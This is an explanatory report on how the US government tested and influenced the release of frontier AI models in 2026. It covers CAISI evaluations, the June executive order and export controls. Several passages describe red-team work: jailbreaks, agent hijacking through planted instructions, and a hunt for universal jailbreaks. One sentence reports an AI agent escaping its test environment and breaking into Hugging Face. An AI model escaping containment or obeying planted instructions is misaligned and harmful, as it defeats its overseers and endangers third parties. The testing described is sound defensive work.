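# The US government's role in reviewing and releasing frontier AI models

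## How Washington came to review AI models

The US government examines some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before companies release them. In 2026 it also began to influence when they are released and who gets access first, although the same administration had promised a year earlier not to interfere with developers. Congress has passed no law establishing this role. Officials have relied on voluntary testing agreements, a June 2026 presidential order, export controls, and an unpublished review procedure that the White House finalised in August.

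### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress calls the term a moving benchmark because each new generation of models resets it. The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders. It also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

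Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developer monitor traffic, add filters, block abusive users, or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers after receiving a government letter at 5:21 p.m. It announced the decision the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

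A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download a copy, run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help). The developer cannot recall the copies.

Governments focus on a model's release because, until then, few people have access to any dangerous abilities it has, and officials can still try to influence the developer's decision. After release, outsiders start looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently block all of them. Timing also matters for defence, because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful for repairing it as for attacking it. A bank or an operating-system maker that gets the model a month early can patch its systems before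 criminals have the same tool.

By this reasoning, open-weight models should worry reviewers most, because no one can intervene after they are published. But the August procedure excludes them, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

Some accidents also happen before any release. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped its test environment during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Officials who first see a model shortly before its launch would be too late to prevent such an accident.

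### The agencies

No single federal body is in charge of AI models. Seven share the work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
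- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic-spying and codebreaking agency, and it handles classified assessment. Its director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to fall under the June order, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. It briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the review procedure in August.
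- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science. Its head is among the officials whom the NSA director consults before designating a model, as the law firm Skadden explains in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services. Its directives bind federal agencies and have no force over AI developers.
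- The Treasury, which oversees much of the financial system, got the job of forming a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies check software flaws and decide which to repair first. It had not specifically asked for 2027 funds for this, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

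Of the seven, only BIS has used a legal power that took a model offline. CAISI, in the same department, can test only what developers agree to show it.

### From the 2023 order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden made the first systematic attempt to collect information on frontier models. His executive order of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Secretary to demand reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and high skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, evasion of human control, and the automated discovery and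 exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the risk that alarmed officials in 2026.

Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how well those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. Until Commerce set its own criteria, these rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster they owned with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

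Computing power was a convenient trigger for the reporting duties because a developer can calculate it before training, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. However, it is a rough proxy for danger. The duties also gave officials information but no power to delay a launch.

Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, remained in place. It had made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces its origin to the Biden order. In a Commerce Department press release dated June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise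 of national security", but the institute's new duties still included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They also included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American ones.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for fewer rules, faster construction and a lead over China. The administration was more hands-off about regulation than about testing, and CAISI continued to evaluate models, including China's DeepSeek. Commerce later cited the plan, in May 2026, as part of the reason it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By early 2026, the government had an office that could measure what a model was capable of but no public procedure for acting on a worrying result.

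### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three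 have since patched these flaws.

The Linux case shows why officials were alarmed. The research group Epoch AI explains that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A known flaw does little harm until someone works out the exact inputs that crash the system or take it over. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

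The British government's AI Security Institute reached a compatible result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute added that cyber performance was already rising fast across the industry.

Anthropic held the model back without an order from any official. A footnote in its *System Card* (2026) states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for managing severe risks, did not require this either. Outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model, and Anthropic was talking to US officials about it, but the company chose who could use it. It gave access for defensive security work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase,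 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it. By late May the partners had identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

In Washington's view, a private company was now deciding which banks, software makers and public bodies could repair their systems first. Anthropic's restraint also did not bind other developers. Within a month, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and that Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. By then the White House was considering an executive order and drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models, even though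 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

Trump signed the order on June 2, after a postponement in May. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, names Mythos as part of the inspiration for the postponed version. The order only partly revives the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months before, although PPC Land (2026) presented it as a revival. Biden had required companies to report on a wide range of dangers but left launch decisions to them. Trump's order is voluntary and focuses on cyber abilities, but it gives officials a part in choosing who receives a model early. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift from AI safety, meaning giving systems human values, to security against attack.

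### Timeline of 2026

- April 7: Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing.
- May 5: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- May: The White House postpones the signing of its AI order; an earlier outline had given the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
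- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for up to 30 days of early access.
- June 5: Trump tells national security agencies, in a separate memorandum, to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public sibling of its new Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards.
- June 12: The Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both worldwide.
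- June 26: OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners only, at the government's request, as OpenAI stated in its announcement.
- Late June: Anthropic receives permission for a partial return of Mythos 5, as Engadget recounts in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifts the controls; Anthropic restores global access to Fable 5 the next day, Fortune (2026) reports.
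- July 9: OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available.
- Mid-July: The White House launches the AI clearinghouse, and CNBC reports that officials now dictate who gets early access, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the break-in; five days later OpenAI says that its own agent was responsible.
- August 3: An official confirms that the review framework is final and gives no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
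- September 10: The framework is still unpublished, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- September 25: Reuters carries a report that the White House wants new models kept from British testers until US systems are secure, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
- October 6: Anthropic expands its own vetting scheme for security professionals to three tiers of access and moves the Glasswing members into it.

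## How CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements

CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Meta does not appear in either announcement.

A White House directive of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing. Its evaluations up to the autumn of 2026 carry the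 older name.

### What each side gives

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding and are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the main terms. Each company gives the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The company and the institute study how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements.

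A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing under the renegotiated memoranda. No public summary lists the clauses that changed, but the emphasis shifted from safety research in the 2024 announcement to national security, information-sharing and America's position in international AI competition in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

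In return for access, a developer gets CAISI's findings and some free expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the governments' knowledge of national security among the benefits. The developer does not get an approval, and neither of NIST's announcements mentions a pass mark, a certificate or any promise that the government will not interfere with a tested model.

Most of the work stays confidential. NIST's summaries omit how early developers must provide a model, how long CAISI may keep testing it and who else may read the results. By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, but NIST did not list them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which launches CAISI examined or whether a developer changed anything afterwards, unless the developer discloses it.

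In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asked for publication to resume. CAISI published two more assessments in July, but both were of Chinese models, so it is still unclear whether it may publish results on American ones.

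A developer can refuse to join, or presumably withhold a particular model or a version without safeguards, with no penalty under the announced terms. CAISI would then have to wait for the release and test the version available to any customer. It already tests Chinese open-weight models after release by downloading them and running them on rented servers. Waiting would limit CAISI more with a closed American model, because it could not switch off the filters around the model and would get access no earlier than criminals do. Refusing may still be unwise for the developer, because other federal offices control export licences and government contracts.

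### An evaluation from access to repair

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they add separate filters that read the traffic and block dangerous exchanges. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, as a business customer would. It used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had the filters turned off but kept their trained refusals.

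CAISI then chooses which subjects to test. OpenAI lists cyber, chemical and biological risks and other matters of national security. CAISI also tests models on software engineering, mathematics and science, mainly to compare their general ability.

Much of the testing is automatic. CAISI puts the model inside a simple agent program, which lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The program gives every model the same allowance of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. Most of the agent tests in the GLM-5.2 report allowed either 500,000 or one million "weighted" tokens per task, with each output token counted in full, each new input token at 25% and each repeated input token at 2%. A model with a larger allowance can try more approaches, so a score applies only to the allowance used in the test. When CAISI runs a downloaded model itself, it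 first reproduces some of the developer's published scores. If they match, a badly configured server is unlikely to be the cause of a later bad result.

Specialists also attack systems by hand. The best public example is their work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI received early access, which let its staff learn how the product was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, partly by using ChatGPT Agent itself. At first they thought the flaws were useless because the product's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control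 the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. This is a good result for cooperation but weaker evidence for testing before launch, since CAISI found the attack in a product that customers could already use. According to CyberScoop, selected outside testers were already searching OpenAI's products for weaknesses. The government team still found something new, apparently because its members knew both conventional hacking and the weaknesses specific to AI agents.

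A chemist without a security clearance may be unable to judge whether a model's advice about a weapon would work, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. It lets evaluators from across the government take part in tests and regularly send feedback. NIST's announcement does not name the taskforce's current members or describe a classified test. The June order created the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, which is separate from the taskforce.

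Finally, CAISI reports to the developer, which decides what to repair. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements". The two sides can then test again. OpenAI's fullest description of this repeated testing covers its biological safeguards, which were tested by UK AISI rather than CAISI. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards on a wide range of questions. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse.

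The teams met about once a week until the launch of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its software, policy enforcement and filter training in response. Near the end, a universal jailbreak still existed, but developing it took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it is specific about failures as well as improvements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is much vaguer. It credits joint work by CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at both companies but gives no figures.

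### Ability and safeguards are separate measurements

CAISI needs different versions of the same model to test its capabilities and its safeguards. Capability tests measure what the model can do with as few restrictions as possible, while safeguard tests measure how much prohibited help a user can get from the commercial version.

| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American models | Outer filters off | Outer filters on, as for the public |
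| Example task | Turn a known browser flaw into a working attack | Answer an openly malicious request, with and without a jailbreak |
| A high score means | The model is skilled | The model complies often |
| Question left open | Can customers reach this skill? | Is the help any good? |

Confusing capability tests with safeguard tests leads to bad conclusions. In a capability test, a refusal can look the same as inability, so testers want the safeguards off. A model that readily answers sensitive questions may also be harmless if its answers are wrong. CAISI's biology safeguard test, for example, records whether a model answers such questions and in how much detail, but does not check whether the answers are accurate.

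CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, show how much the wording of a request can matter. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-development tasks without the malicious framing, and it never refused, over as many as 300 turns. Refusals offer little protection if they depend on attackers stating their intent, and even less in an open-weight model, because users can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model, since they measure misuse by prompting alone.

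Chemistry has the same problem of intent, since one procedure may make a medicine or a poison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

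Correct answers do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with them, so evaluators also consider uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows. Measuring uplift directly would mean comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not, which is much slower than grading 600 answers. The government's method, set out in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is still a draft, dated November 24 and open for comment until February 22, 2027.

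### What a score means

The GLM-5.2 report gives its scores with margins of error, so it is a good one to work through. These are some of its capability results, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
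| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to sixteen "flags", starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then reading and changing the program's memory, and finally running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of available flags that the model earns. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, which would be about 140 of 656 flags if all sixteen were available for every flaw.

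A model can earn a respectable score from early steps alone, so 21.4% does not mean that GLM-5.2 can take over one browser in five. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% without ever getting as far as running its own code. The most capable models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This count is a better guide to the risk of real attacks than the percentage.

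The margins are standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary by chance. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench by 2.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice the standard error, so this lead could be luck. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be luck. Every model scores 97% or more on the mathematics test, which has become too easy to be useful for ranking them.

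Scores in different rows can't be compared, because the tests differ in difficulty. A model's score on the same test can also change between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, a change of almost three standard errors. A difference of a few points between models in separate reports is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

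CAISI also combines many tests into one number, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − δ*j*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the observed results. It then puts the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

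CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 points (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time. For a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 5% of the time, the predicted rate for GPT-5.5 is about 43%. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no threshold above which a model is considered dangerous.

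CAISI measured the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put it eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The difference in scores was much wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, and 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

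There are two plausible explanations. Answers to public tests can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, which CAISI tries to avoid by keeping PortBench private. Or DeepSeek may have reported results for the subjects in which its model was strongest. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But the measured lag still depends on which subjects the tests cover and how they are weighted. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and different weights would have produced a different lag. For example, GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older in overall ability, but one about four months older in cyber skills alone.

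### The reports on Chinese models

CAISI's first large comparison, published in September 2025, was also its most political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as those built on American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

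CAISI's published comparisons have not all favored American models, despite the commerce secretary's rhetoric. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of CAISI's seven tests. CAISI also found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to the model were more successful, and American closed models resisted tailored attacks for longer. In November 2025 CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to that time.

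The joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights. As well as ExploitBench, the two institutes used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

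Even one success in ten matters, because an attacker can try again. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders and carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could also run only some of their tests, so its overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

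CAISI's published reports include American models mainly for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report shows that Mythos Preview is far better than GLM-5.2 at browser attacks, but the public doesn't know what CAISI told Anthropic about Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested the safeguards of Fable 5, the Anthropic model that Commerce placed under export controls in June.

### Money and staff

The centre does this on a small budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Anthropic committed more than six times as much in usage credits to Project Glasswing alone. NIST's May announcement includes the number of evaluations but not the number of employees.

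Almost everyone who has commented wants the centre to have more resources. IFP estimates that even a limited version, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him at a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The two figures differ mostly because of disagreement about what the centre should do. Examining every major American release before launch, with specialists in several kinds of weapon and a second round of tests after fixes, is much more work than comparing a new Chinese model with American ones, which takes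 a few weeks and a standard set of tests.

The centre has other duties. Besides the draft on uplift, NIST lists new guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. Outside partners can do some of the work. Scale AI says it could build tests like DualChem for any subject the government cares about, but officials would still have to interpret the results and decide what to do about them, as Scale's head of policy accepts.

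CAISI's defenders can cite the ChatGPT Agent attack as proof that a small team can find what a rich company missed, but they worry more about politics. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asks Congress to authorise the centre, fund it better and protect it from changes of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes a similar case for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a legal foundation and slightly more money. Without such a law, a hostile administration could easily close or redirect the centre.

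CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Chris Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, resigned three months after his appointment (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while the Commerce Department looked for a successor.

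## What the June 2026 executive order sets up

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the leading role in deciding which models need federal attention. CAISI does not appear in the text, and its parent, NIST, is only one of several offices that the agencies in charge must consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that the order puts an intelligence agency in the lead for evaluating commercial AI.

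Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 tells agencies to strengthen the defences of military and civilian networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists and look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws. Section 4 asks the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 sets up a procedure for new models.

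### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a procedure for using it. The officials were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary), acting through the NSA director; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

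Clause 3(a) covers the test, a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. On a strict reading, the director determines only the threshold. But a summary that officials shared with industry in May gave the NSA the final say on which systems count as covered, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

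Section 3 covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements. Because the criterion is what a model can do, one with excellent safeguards can still be covered.

Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But secrecy does stop developers from training their models for the test. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the order overall but told the Associated Press that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent".

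Clause 3(b) describes the procedure, a "voluntary framework" that officials must design together with developers. It lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.

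The text in the Federal Register counts the 30 days back from the release to "other" trusted partners, as the Council on Foreign Relations correctly notes. The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The public release comes later, and the order sets no minimum or maximum time between the two releases. Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from the public release, including Breaking Defense (2026) and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*.

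### An imaginary model goes through the procedure

Suppose that a developer finishes training a model called Heron in late August 2026. Under the text of the order alone, without whatever the unpublished August framework adds, its path to release could look like this:

- **September 1:** The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It could also decline to ask, since no clause lets the NSA demand a model. The government has no deadline for its answer.
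- **September 15:** The NSA director designates Heron as covered. The developer may learn the result without learning the threshold, and the order provides no appeal.
- **September 15 to October 15:** Federal agencies have access to Heron, under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer could refuse, or offer a week, because 30 days is a maximum. The order does not specify which agencies run tests in this period or whether they get a version without safeguards.
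- **October 15:** Heron goes to the trusted partners, perhaps some banks, a power company and an operating-system maker. The developer could instead pick its own partners, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, or have none. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle a disagreement about them.
- **November 12:** The developer releases Heron to everyone. It needs no one's approval, and it chose the four-week gap itself.

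The order does not cover what happens if, on October 10, government testers find that Heron can take over a bank's network. Officials could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse. This gap was apparently deliberate. On May 20, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources familiar with the draft who said it would postpone deciding what to do after a bad result, as the signed version does.

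The order also leaves open questions that would come up soon after launch, including whether an improved version of Heron needs a new determination and whether the threshold rises as models improve. If the threshold stays fixed, almost every new frontier model will eventually exceed it, and a procedure meant for exceptional models will become routine. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a technology industry source asked whether a company could share a model with allied countries' testers while the US government had it. The signed text does not settle this, and by September it had led to a dispute over British testers.

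### The clearinghouse and early access for defenders

The order includes trusted partners because it treats a covered model as a defensive tool as well as a danger. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing's launch partners, by contrast, included some of the largest companies in the world, which already have big security teams.

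However, partners with early access who run a powerful model over their software will find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and two partners who use the same open-source library will find many of the same flaws. Announcing a repair is also risky, because a criminal can work backwards from the patch to an attack, as models do in ExploitBench, and use it on anyone who is slow to install the patch. Someone therefore has to decide which flaws to repair first and how to distribute the repairs.

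Section 2(d) gives this job to an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury had to form it within 30 days, by July 2, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is separate from the section 3 procedure, so a company can report flaws without submitting a model. The White House (2026) launched it under the name Gold Eagle, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to July 14, 12 days after the deadline.

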